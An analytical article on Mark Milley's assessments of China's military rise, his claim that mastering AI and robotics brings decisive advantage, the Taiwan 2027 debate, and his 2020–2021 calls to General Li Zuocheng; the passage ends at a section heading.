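# Mark Milley on US–China competition in military AI and deterrence

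## Milley's assessment of China's military rise and its use of AI

Mark Milley, a US Army general, was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019 to 2023. The Chairman is the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces and advises the president and the defense secretary, but commands no forces. Milley's influence therefore came from his advice and his public arguments, many of which concerned China. He argued that China's military was catching up with America's and that the country that made the best military use of AI and robotics would have a decisive advantage. He also argued that the two militaries had to keep talking to avoid an unintended war. After retiring, he returned to these themes with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

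The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military, including its navy, air force and missile troops. The Communist Party controls it through the Central Military Commission, headed by China's leader, Xi Jinping. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, found that the demand for loyalty to the Party dominates defense policy and permeates the PLA's culture. Any plan to hand military decisions to software must satisfy that demand.

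Milley often discussed future war using a distinction from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. *Strategic Inflection Point* (Milley, 2023) defines war's unchanging nature as a violent contest of wills over political aims, and its changing character as how, where and with what weapons people fight. He believed the character of war was changing more fundamentally than ever before, mainly because of cheap sensors, drones and AI.

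Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking by convincing it that the attack would fail or do it more harm than good. According to NGAUS's *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence* (2023), Milley said in a June 2023 speech at the National Press Club that deterrence requires the United States to have power and the will to use it, and the adversary to know this and be rational. Even then, he said, there is only a probability that deterrence will hold. Crisis stability is a related condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or is likely to strike through fear or error. The two can conflict, because forces strong enough to deter an attack may also look strong enough to launch one.

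### The closing gap

In December 2020 Milley told Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution that the US military was "extraordinarily capable", but that the gaps between it and China or Russia had "closed a little bit" over the previous 10 to 20 years. *Milley Makes Case for U.S. Military Keeping Up With Global, Technology Changes* (Garamone, 2020) explains that China and Russia studied how American forces worked and modernized their own while the US fought insurgencies. China also had a fast-growing economy to pay for this. By 2020 the PLA had become the "pacing threat", the rival against which the Pentagon measures itself, a position the Soviet military held when Milley became an officer in 1980.

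Milley used sharper language in August 2021, when he told a naval conference that China would be "a major agent of change" to the international order and was building a world-class navy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As China's Military Might Rises, the US Must Master Change* compared 297 deployable American ships with an estimated 335 Chinese surface ships. Milley put less weight on the number of weapons than on what they could do.

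In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a hypersonic weapon that August, sending it around the Earth at low altitude and missing the target by more than 30 kilometers. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on their way to a target. *Gen. Milley calls Chinese weapon test 'very concerning'* (Burns, 2021) reports that Chinese officials said they had tested technology for a reusable space vehicle. Milley was the first top Pentagon official to confirm the weapon test, according to DW's *US general confirms China's advances in hypersonic race* (2021). He said it was "very close" to a Sputnik moment, referring to the 1957 Soviet satellite that made Americans fear they were falling behind.

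A week later he took part of that back. Sputnik had been new in 1957, he said, whereas the United States had been working on hypersonic missiles for years. Bertuca (2021) reported in *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'* that Milley instead saw the test, together with four decades of Chinese advances, as evidence of a "shift in geostrategic power" toward a world of three great military powers. He expected such a world to be less stable than the Cold War, so he named clear communication between the two sides as a third part of deterrence, alongside capability and will. He had already acted on this principle in two calls to his Chinese counterpart. The revised claim is better because it rests on a forty-year trend rather than a single test, which missed by 30 kilometers and proves little about the balance of power.

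By 2023 Milley was writing that China had the "stated intention" of exceeding US military capability in the Western Pacific within a decade and globally by 2049. In his Press Club speech, he described the first goal as regional hegemony in Asia within ten years. The Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) lists China's published goals in its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The goal for 2049 is to turn the armed forces into "world-class forces", and it does not mention surpassing any other country. American officials infer that aim from China's goals. The inference is reasonable, and the report also reflects it, describing an ambition to displace the United States as the most powerful nation. But it is an American interpretation of Chinese aims, so "stated" is too strong a word for it.

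Later evidence about China's forces favors Milley. The department reported that China's announced defense budget had nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as Party leader. China's fleet of reconnaissance satellites had more than tripled between 2018 and January 2024, and its missiles and aircraft could probably strike effectively out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. According to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026), a Washington consultancy has since found that China spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does. That comparison covers only equipment and does not measure combat experience. The PLA has not fought in decades, and it has never fought with its present weapons or organization.

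### Taiwan and the year 2027

The best-known date in this debate is 2027, and it concerns Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In 2021 Philip Davidson, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned of a narrowing period in which China would be able to move against Taiwan, which became known as the "Davidson window". Fox News traced the later fixation on 2027 to this warning. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, and many people in Washington took that as the date of a war.

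Milley explained at the Press Club that Xi had told his generals to build the ability to take Taiwan by 2027, but had not said that he had decided to attack. Delaney's *Xi Jinping has yet to decide whether to order Taiwan unification* quotes Milley paraphrasing the order as "you develop the capability to do that; we'll make the decision later". The difference matters because deterrence aims to influence the decision. Washington can do little to stop China from building landing ships and missiles, but it can try to ensure that whenever Xi considers an attack, he expects to lose or to suffer more harm than Taiwan is worth to him.

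Milley's claim that Xi had set the Taiwan task "publicly" is poorly supported. The Chinese leadership announced a 2027 goal in October 2020, but its published text mentions only faster modernization, and the Department of War noted that China has not revealed the goal's significant requirements. The link to an invasion comes mostly from American officials. Chinese media lent it some support by tying the goal to countering US forces and pressing Taiwan's leaders into negotiations.

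The same distinction explains how Milley could warn about Chinese power and also call war "neither inevitable nor imminent". In a March 2023 interview reported by the Taipei Times, he asked people to "lower the rhetoric", which he thought could "overheat the environment". He worried that an incident could escalate out of control into war, and loose talk makes that more likely. He also thought an invasion would be difficult, because Taiwan had about 170,000 active troops and a million or more reservists, and the PLA had no recent experience of war. In a fuller account in the Washington Times (2023), he said China would have to cross a hundred miles of water, clear mines, hold beachheads against counterattack and then fight through cities in mountainous country. He called this "a real heavy lift" and believed the Chinese knew it. He considered their leaders ruthless but careful to weigh losses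 and risks, and he saw no training on the scale that an invasion would need.

Milley still wanted arms to reach Taiwan quickly, and he thought the United States had three or four years to change Beijing's calculation. He also wanted American forces to be "overwhelmingly better" than China's, which is in tension with his call for calm. According to the Pentagon, PLA writers see American efforts to strengthen deterrence in Asia as a challenge to China's national goals, and they object to the label "pacing threat", or at least treat it as proof of hostility. Milley's answer was to combine military strength with communication. It is harder to establish whether this reassures anyone in Beijing than whether American forces are strong.

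Milley's argument for calm is also incomplete, because nearly all of it concerns a landing. The Department of War describes three other options for China, none of which requires an army to cross the strait: pressure and limited attacks short of full war, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and a blockade. In October 2024 the PLA simulated a blockade of Taiwan's key ports, with an aircraft carrier group to the east of the island. The department agrees with Milley about the landing itself. It judged that China almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to carry a large-scale assault, and it saw no sign of a significant expansion in the number of tank landing ships. The PLA has been training with civilian ferries instead.

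In December 2025 the Department of War wrote that Chinese leaders expect to have a military that could win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. The two assessments are compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because the first concerns ability and the second intention. Bryce Barros, a defense analyst in Taiwan, made the same point to reporters in TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027*. The agencies' judgment contradicts a widespread interpretation of what Burns had said, as Liang (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Intelligence*, but it does not contradict Milley. The agencies also shared Milley's view of the difficulty, writing that Chinese officials recognize that an amphibious invasion would carry "a high risk of failure".

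This supports Milley's reading fairly strongly, but a judgment about current plans can become outdated within a week, and the agencies also found "steady but uneven" progress toward the forces an invasion would need. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) complained that the agencies had hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis, which is what a planner most needs to know.

### An AI commander in a laboratory

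As Chairman, Milley usually spoke of AI as something that every advanced military could acquire. He later became more specific about China. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, an essay chiefly about reforming the US military, Milley and Schmidt (2024) wrote that the PLA had created an AI commander with "supreme authority" in large virtual war games. They added that Beijing forbids AI systems from making choices in live situations, but that it might pass lessons from the simulations to human officers and might one day lift the ban. They also described a Chinese concept called "multidomain precision warfare" and noted that the Chinese company DJI makes an estimated 70 percent of the world's commercial drones.

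The drone figure measures civilian industry, so it gives some indication of how many cheap aircraft Chinese factories could produce in a war, but very little of what PLA units already have. The evidence for the warfare concept is stronger. The Department of War describes it as the PLA's core operational concept, under discussion since 2021. A network of sensors and command systems would gather data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, AI would help process it quickly, and commanders would direct combined force at weak points in the American system. The concept is still a design, and the department expects the PLA to have trouble coordinating strikes between its services.

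The account of the AI commander comes from Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post. It describes a program at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University in Shijiazhuang. A team led by a senior engineer, Jia Chenxing, published a paper on the program in a Chinese journal in May 2024. The program imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought, personality and flaws. It commands all branches of the PLA in computer war games, and its makers keep it in the laboratory.

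Chen's account of the restriction is narrower than Milley and Schmidt's. He tied it to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. He also wrote that drones and robotic dogs at the front were gaining freedom of movement and "the power to fire", while people kept authority at headquarters. The original report is therefore evidence of a ban on AI generals, but not of a broader ban on AI choices in live situations.

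The story itself warrants caution. In January 2024 the same newspaper reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in Baidu, the company behind one of them, fell 11.5 percent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* called that report a complete misrepresentation of a vague and badly written paper. The paper had appeared in the journal Command Control & Simulation. Chen gave his source as "Common Control & Simulation", which looks like the same publication. The AI commander may still exist, and the Pentagon thinks the PLA is almost certainly adding AI to its war games, but one newspaper's reading of one paper is weak evidence for a claim about what the Chinese military "has already created".

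Better evidence of automation comes from lower down the chain of command. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025), the arms maker Norinco supplied a system for a PLA exercise that sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans and distributed firing information. Reuters (2025) reviewed two years of patents, tenders and research papers and found PLA bodies seeking AI to analyze satellite and drone images quickly. One tender asked for robot dogs to scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it, a common difficulty with tenders, which show what a buyer wants but not whether it was delivered.

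### Commanders, data and computing power

Chinese officers write a great deal about whether AI should command. The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, runs a regular column on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war with AI at its center. In that column, two scholars from the Joint Operations College considered how artificial general intelligence might change war, according to the introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number of articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the number that explicitly reserved the final decision for a human commander grew faster, from 45 to 153. The usual argument for this is that only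 a person can bear the responsibility of war.

These keyword counts come from an official newspaper, so they can show which position the leadership authorizes but not what officers believe or what engineers are building. Milley and Schmidt described at least that authorized position correctly.

Their claim that China's authoritarian structure had made the PLA "especially adroit" at pushing through change is less well supported. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most experienced generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Only one of the six officers Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, and he made his career in internal discipline. Lim cites work by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of PLA procurement requests. They found AI prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and tracking submarines,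 and suggested that the leadership may want AI to make up for officers it does not trust.

Lim doubts that this can work, because frightened officers report what their superiors want to hear. Inflated figures for readiness and training then go into the systems meant to correct human error, and the systems' advice is wrong in the same direction. He found well over a hundred articles that discuss both AI and data integrity, but none that names the purges as a source of bad data. The argument applies to decision aids built on staff reports but hardly at all to a drone that recognizes vehicles from camera images, so PLA weapons could improve quickly while the advice reaching Xi gets worse.

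In 2024 Milley and Schmidt wrote that the United States had the best AI systems and spent the most on them, but that China and Russia were "swiftly gaining ground". Part of China's gain has come from distilling American models. Toner (2026) explained distillation to a Senate committee as prompting one AI model for outputs that are then used to train another. She cited a report by the US company Anthropic that three Chinese commercial firms had used over 24,000 accounts on its service for this purpose. Baptista (2026) reported in July, based on more than 80 papers and patents, that PLA researchers were also using US models to train defense systems.

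In the clearest case, researchers at a unit that works on military intelligence and cyber warfare could not use an outside model on classified material in regular operation, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and trained a Chinese model on them. That model could then run entirely inside military networks. Other researchers shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could keep analyzing video and supporting targeting decisions after losing its radio link. Reuters did not name an American model in the drone case, and distillation is common across the industry, so not all of the 80 documents show borrowing from US companies. Chinese officials reject the accusation of theft and say that American firms do similar things.

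China is also shrinking its models because US export controls restrict its access to the most advanced chips. Chinese authorities have responded with subsidies for models light enough to run on drones, satellites and other small devices. The lack of computing power therefore limits China much more in building the largest general models than in putting a narrow skill on a weapon. A distilled model keeps only some of the abilities of the model it learned from, which may be enough to recognize a ship but probably not to plan a campaign.

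It is uncertain how this compares with American military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) warned that it is difficult to establish how far either military has come in developing and adopting the technology, and secrecy on both sides has not eased since. In a small sign of change, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper in January 2026 on how to stop outsiders from distilling Chinese models.

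## The claim that mastering AI brings decisive advantage

For Milley, a decisive advantage meant a lead large enough to settle a war, or at least its opening phase. His wording of the claim changed between 2020 and 2024, and some of the changes altered what he was claiming.

### How the wording changed

The earliest version of the claim is the strongest and has the most conditions. In his December 2020 talk at the Brookings Institution, Milley said that "a decisive advantage in the next conflict" would go to the country that mastered all the new technologies and had the right doctrines, organizations and leaders to go with them. Brookings printed "doctrines", while Garamone's report for the Pentagon has "documents". "Doctrines" must be right, since much of the argument depends on doctrine, the agreed way in which a force fights.

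By August 2021 Milley was more careful. Vergun reports in *Milley Discusses What It Takes to Remain World's Preeminent Fighting Force* that he told a naval conference the country that mastered the technologies was "likely to have a significant, and perhaps decisive advantage". The word "perhaps" makes decisive advantage a possibility rather than a prediction, so a country could master the technologies and gain only a significant advantage.

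That December he added a different kind of limit, one of time. Speaking to a Wall Street Journal gathering of chief executives, he predicted "an extraordinary advantage, at least in the opening rounds of an armed conflict", as Garamone reports in *Deterrence Ensures Great Power Competition Doesn't Become War, Milley Says*. A country with such an advantage could win the first weeks and still lose the war.

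In June 2023 Milley returned to the stronger word, "decisive", and kept the time limit. In *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war* (2023), an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, he expected "a decisive advantage at the beginning of the next conflict". "Decisive" fits poorly with "at the beginning", because an early lead decides a war only if the war ends before the other side can recover.

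Milley dropped the time limit again in July 2024, after retiring. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) quotes him as saying that the country that "optimizes" the technologies would have a "very significant — and potentially decisive — advantage". Ceder's *One third of US military could be robotic by 2039* (2024), which covers the same event, paraphrases him as saying that the advantage would go to whoever adopted them quickest. These claims differ because a military can adopt the technologies quickly but combine them badly. The direct quotation is the better guide to what Milley thought.

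The 2021 versions of the claim are the easiest to defend. The unqualified version also depends on the next great-power war being short. Milley raised that possibility more as a worry than as a position he argued for.

### From open technology to deterrence

Milley told the naval conference that the technologies were "available right now to every country in the world" and that few of them were secret. By his reasoning, owning them therefore gives no country a lasting lead, which has to come from combining them with the right training, doctrine, organization and leaders.

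Milley explained why the combination matters in a May 2023 speech, later published as an article in *Innovation and National Security* (Milley 2023). Sensors, from satellites to fitness watches, can now find almost anyone on Earth's surface. "What you can see, you can shoot", he said, and long-range weapons shoot farther, faster and more accurately than before. Robots can move and fight without crews. AI then speeds up decisions, which Milley explained using the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making in four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A commander who completes the loop first acts while his opponent is still reacting to an earlier situation. Milley's example was Napoleon, who, he said, wrote his orders at two in the morning and had his marshals attacking before the British had finished their tea.

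All of this cuts the time between seeing a target and hitting it, for the enemy as well. Milley therefore expected troops to survive only in small, scattered units that kept moving and had leaders who could act without waiting for orders.

The last step, deterrence, is the weakest. By Milley's own account, it works only if the adversary knows how strong the United States is. Satellites can count ships and missile launchers, but a lead in doctrine and quick junior officers is hard to see before a war, and an adversary who cannot see it has no reason to hold back. Milley also warned in *Strategic Inflection Point* that American forces can no longer assume dominance on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace. The Pentagon would therefore have to build the lead Milley wanted and then convince its rivals that the lead was real.

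### Germany between the wars

His favorite example was Germany in the 1920s and 1930s. Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all had tanks, trucks, aircraft and radio, but only the German army combined them into a new way of fighting at the start of the Second World War. In blitzkrieg, or "lightning war", aircraft struck communications and supply lines while armored columns broke through the front and kept going, and radio coordinated them. Germany overran most of Europe in 18 months.

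Milley always conceded that the industrial power of the United States, together with the Soviet Union and the other Allies, then defeated Germany. But he argued that the Allies had time to recover, and that Americans "might not have 18 months" in the next war. Milley and Schmidt went further in their 2024 essay, arguing that Germany's early edge "could well have proved decisive" if it had run its industry better, chosen its strategy more wisely or built an atomic bomb first.

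The example supports the claim that combining technologies matters more than owning them. It doesn't support the claim about deterrence, because Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939 despite whatever edge the German army had. Its implication for decisiveness is unfavourable to the United States, because if industrial output settles a long war, the country to worry about is the one with the most factories. Anne Neuberger, then a White House adviser on cyber and emerging technology, spoke at the same Axios event as Milley. She called scaling up manufacturing the weakest area for the United States and said that China had become "the manufacturer of America", according to Axios' *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst "the most fundamental change"*.

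A short war is most plausible over Taiwan. Milley and Schmidt noted that the defenders would have to hit an enormous number of landing craft in a very short time, and thought unmanned systems might be the only way to do it. The defenders would need different weapons from Ukraine's, including underwater drones, sea mines that can move by themselves and aircraft that can fly much longer over water. An early advantage could well be decisive there, and if so, it would belong to the defender.

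### What he wanted done

As Chairman, Milley put his hopes in the Joint Warfighting Concept, which describes how the American services should fight together in a future war. By 2023, planners had spent four years on it. The concept includes "expanded maneuver", which means moving through space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum as well as over land, sea and air. It also includes "pulsed operations", in which forces gather their strength for a burst of action to create or exploit an opening. Milley traced the concept back to AirLand Battle, the Army's 1980s doctrine for stopping a larger Soviet force in Europe.

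He also wanted a new organization to turn the concept into equipment and training. His model was Army Futures Command, which put a single four-star general in charge of thinking about the Army's future. A joint version would study future wars, test ideas in experiments and give the force of the 2030s a senior advocate in budget meetings, where present needs usually take priority. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* later concluded that the Joint Warfighting Concept only begins to prepare the department for advanced AI, and called for more authoritative doctrine. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Milley had also presented the concept as a first step.

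The 2024 essay, his first after retiring, focused on procurement and organization. Milley and Schmidt wanted shorter contracts in place of ten-year procurement cycles, which can tie the Pentagon to a system long after it is outdated. They also wanted more suppliers. In 2022, five large companies received over 30 percent of the department's contract money, and in 2023 less than one percent of its contracts went to firms backed by venture capital. The essay called for large numbers of cheap drones and for small, mobile units that, like special forces, would have the authority to make their own combat decisions. Such units could keep fighting if an enemy cut their links to headquarters.

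In an NPR interview that August, published as KSJD's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*, Schmidt said that Ukrainian developers worked in cycles of three to six weeks, while the Pentagon's process suited weapons that take 15 years. He suggested setting aside five or ten percent of the military's budget for entirely new things. Milley liked the idea but thought it "a very difficult sell" in Washington.

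Much of the essay's case rests on cost. A simple drone that its pilot steers by onboard camera can cost $500, and Milley and Schmidt wrote that ten of them can immobilize a $10 million Russian tank, which costs 2,000 times as much as the ten drones combined. They added that such drones accounted for more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks that Ukraine had recently destroyed. Even a large MQ-9 Reaper drone costs about a quarter as much as an F-35 fighter. Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, while stopping it cost Israel and the United States more than $2 billion.

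These figures show why cheap weapons attract poor armies, but they overstate the drone's cost advantage. The price of ten drones doesn't include operators, jamming or failed attacks, and the $2 billion bought protection for whatever the missiles would have hit. A defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the damage it prevents as well as the price of the incoming drone.

The essay recommends that the Pentagon buy from startups, then immediately discloses that Schmidt "has been a longtime investor in defense technology companies". He therefore stood to gain if Washington took the advice. That is a reason to check the figures on contracts and costs independently, though it does not make them wrong. Milley had been urging faster adoption for years before he wrote with Schmidt.

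### The forecasts and the position in 2026

Milley also gave a timeline for the change. In his June 2023 National Press Club speech, he estimated that a third of advanced militaries would be robotic, as Garamone reported in *Milley Makes Case for Rules-Based Order, Deterrence in New Era*. He returned to the subject a year later at a Washington Post event, which MeriTalk covered, and again at the Axios event that July.

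| Date | Forecast | Falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | "Real, significant use" of the new technologies by advanced societies | Mid-2030s to about 2050 | Garamone |
| May 2023 | Air, naval and tank forces at least partly without crews | 2033 to 2038 | Milley |
| June 2023 | At least a third of advanced militaries robotic | 2033 to 2038 | Garamone |
| June 2024 | Sophisticated militaries "become robotic", but not completely | 2034 to 2039 | MeriTalk |
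| July 2024 | A quarter to a third of the US military robotic | 2034 to 2039 | Ceder |

Milley's first forecast underestimated the pace of change. Within four years, he was describing a war in Ukraine with thousands of drones in the sky, some using AI to avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets. He told NPR that Ukraine and Gaza were showing "movie trailers" of future warfare.

Milley's forecast that a third of the American military will be robotic cannot be proved wrong before the 2030s, and it may be hard to test even then, because he did not say what he was counting. If he meant machines, a few hundred thousand $500 drones would make most of the military robotic without changing how the rest of it fights. The forecast would be much harder to meet if he meant a third of combat units or of the budget. He also expected the number of human troops to fall, which is easier to measure. "Robotic"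 is also a broader term than "autonomous". It can include the Reaper, which a crew on the ground flies by remote control, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

By 2026 officials in Washington had largely adopted Milley's diagnosis. Annett and Giordano (2026) reported in January, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thought the department had historically underused AI. Stassis (2026) reported, in *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*, that Dan Caine, the current Chairman, said in September that AI and autonomous systems were changing the character of war.

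The largest step so far is a plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robot-warfare command led by a four-star general in its draft defense bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own version on September 30. He said the lesson of Ukraine was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but the need for a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Milley had been saying much the same since 2020. Hegseth also promised to combine procurement with operations and create military careers in robotics, and each service is to set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

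The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A November 30 memo, obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), aims for a nominee as commander by January 7 and initial operations by October 1, 2027. The plan needs legislation, although the memo says that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the money to start is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass. Also in October, the retired general David Petraeus praised the command but still called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change", according to *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026). Two years after the essay, the United States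 has a plan and deadlines for the kind of reform Milley wanted, but has not yet shown that it can carry them out.

Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent pointed out that Hegseth left out France's eventual victory in the Hundred Years' War. The example has the same problem as blitzkrieg, in that the side that won battles with a new way of fighting still lost the war.

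Milley's last known statement of the decisive-advantage argument is from August 2024, in the essay and the NPR interview, though he has spoken in public since. In October 2025 he named the invasion of Ukraine and China's rise as major challenges to the world order, according to the Watson School of International and Public Affairs' *Fmr. Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman assesses domestic, global orders* (2025). He also spoke to students at Georgetown University on February 23, 2026 (McCourt School, 2026).

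### Objections

The journalist Spencer Ackerman attacked *Strategic Inflection Point* soon after it appeared. In *Mark Milley's Last Mistake*, published in Forever Wars, he complained that Milley listed drones, robots, sensors, AI and long-range weapons without saying which mattered most, and that the Joint Warfighting Concept continued what the military had been doing for at least 40 years. Milley could reply that ranking the parts is a mistake because the advantage comes from combining them, and that the concept had produced a list of required capabilities to guide spending. That would only partly answer the criticism, because the military has to choose which weapons to fund and the article offers little help in choosing. The 2024 essay does better because it clearly favors cheap drones over more expensive jets and tanks. Ackerman also has a point about continuity, which Milley partly granted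 by tracing the concept to AirLand Battle.

Austin Bay, a columnist on military affairs, thought the essay's main theme was old. In *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future*, Bay (2024) recalled that the United States had been hunting terrorists with armed Predator drones for over two decades. But the Predator was a costly aircraft that relatively few crews flew against enemies with little means of shooting it down, unlike a $500 weapon that an army can lose by the thousand. Bay's other argument is better. He wrote that neither Russia nor Ukraine can suppress the other's air defenses, whereas American forces can, and that counter-drone weapons such as microwave emitters are arriving. The war in Ukraine may therefore be a poor guide to how the United States would fight. American experience since then gives his argument less support. Scharre (2026), an analyst of military technology,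 called the recent conflict with Iran America's "first taste of a new era of warfare", in which cheap drones and AI help smaller states and armed groups to compete.

Milley's claim also conflicts with the conclusion of Scharre, who expects drones and AI to give the United States no lead like the one it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Milley's own premise, that everyone can get the technology, makes this outcome quite likely. He would answer that the lead must come from organization, which is slower to copy, but he was complaining about the Pentagon's record on organization.

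The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay that the fighting in Ukraine showed evolution more than revolution. Tank losses were heavy but comparable to those of the world wars, and attacks succeeded or failed largely according to how well troops took cover, spread out and coordinated their weapons. Drones have multiplied since then, and the share of tank kills that Milley and Schmidt attributed to drones suggests a real change in how armies destroy armor, but it does not show that drones decide campaigns. Milley was in some ways closer to Biddle than his rhetoric suggests. He wrote in 2023 that the war in Ukraine had shown technology alone does not guarantee success, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that one of his "big takeaways" from the war was how hard it is to conquer a people who fight back. Biddle's evidence counts heavily against Milley's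 talk of the greatest change in the history of war, but much less against his claim that armies gain by combining new weapons well.

A further objection is that seeking dominance feeds an arms race. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the peace-research group Project Ploughshares, describes the belief that the most advanced AI will dominate war as a wager driving investment from Washington to Beijing. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) notes experts' fears that such rivalries could add to the dangers. If the advantage is greatest in the opening rounds, as Milley's wording suggests, each side also has a reason to start the fighting, which undermines crisis stability.

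Milley held that competition between great powers was probably unavoidable and that visible American strength would keep it from turning into war. Schmidt told NPR that someone would invent the technology "one way or the other" and that he wanted it to happen on American terms. That is a fair reason for building these systems, but not for fielding them before they work. Milley seems to have seen the danger. In the June 2023 interview in which he predicted a decisive advantage, he also suggested that international agreements might limit how militaries use AI.

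## The calls to General Li and the case for open military channels

Milley acted on his belief in communication in two video calls to General Li Zuocheng. Li was chief of the Joint Staff Department, the PLA's operational command organ, which made him Milley's nearest Chinese counterpart. The two had met in Beijing in August 2016, when Milley was the US Army's chief of staff. They spoke on October 30, 2020, four days before the presidential election, and again on January 8, 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. The calls became a scandal in September 2021, when Washington Post journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in their book *Peril*.

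Milley answered with a memorandum to the Senate, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, which includes a dated list of events. The memorandum is his own defense, and he chose its contents, but many entries involve other officials, who could have contradicted him.

### From August 2020 to January 2021

US–China relations were already bad when Chinese fears of a conflict began. In July 2020 the State Department ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, and China made the United States close its consulate in Chengdu. In August the US health secretary visited Taiwan, and the PLA protested repeatedly about American activity near China. Several Chinese scholars said that the Trump administration might provoke a conflict to win the election. By mid-September PLA officials were saying that China's leaders feared such a plot, and Chinese state media soon speculated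 about an "October Surprise". In mid-October the PLA accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. On October 21 foreign media claimed that all five of the PLA's regional commands were on high alert.

The next day Defense Secretary Mark Esper spoke with Milley and Admiral Davidson, the Indo-Pacific commander, and directed Milley to contact Li. Milley made the call on October 30 and e-mailed a summary to the secretary's office the same day.

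On November 1 he told his staff to arrange another call, and they proposed November 18, but it did not take place. Trump dismissed Esper on November 9 and replaced him with Christopher Miller as acting secretary. In December the PLA refused to attend a meeting on maritime safety that Davidson's command had called. On December 31 the PLA asked for a call and offered January 8 or January 15. On January 4 the two sides confirmed the call for January 8.

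China asked for the second call six days before the attack on the Capitol. *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (Lemire and Burns, 2021) gives the common account that the call was meant to calm Chinese fears about the attack. The attack probably shaped what the two men said, but it did not prompt China's request.

### How the link works

The Defense Telephone Link is, despite its name, a secure video connection between Washington and Beijing, and calls must be arranged in advance. Before each request for a call, Milley's staff agreed on his aims with the Pentagon's senior official for China and shared his talking points with the secretary's staff, Davidson's command and the State Department. The defense attaché's office at the US embassy in Beijing then sent the request to the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. Milley wrote that this took "days if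 not weeks" and that he had "no other means of communicating with the PLA".

The October call took eight days to arrange, even with the defense secretary behind it. Esper gave his direction on a Thursday, and about half of that time had passed by the following Monday, when the list first mentions contact with the attaché's office at the embassy. On Wednesday and Thursday of that week, American and Chinese officials held a working group on how to communicate in a crisis. Milley rehearsed on Thursday and spoke to Li on Friday.

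China requested the January call, which also took eight days to arrange. After the November request, however, Milley and Li did not speak for more than two months. In their first call, in December 2019, they had agreed to talk every quarter. They spoke again in April 2020, but then nearly seven months passed before the October call, as relations worsened.

Only the two generals appeared on screen, but both had staff in the room. Milley's staff usually included a political adviser from the State Department and his directors for intelligence and for strategy. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) reports that *Peril* described the calls as "secret". Many people in the government knew about them, though the public did not.

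### Why reassure a rival

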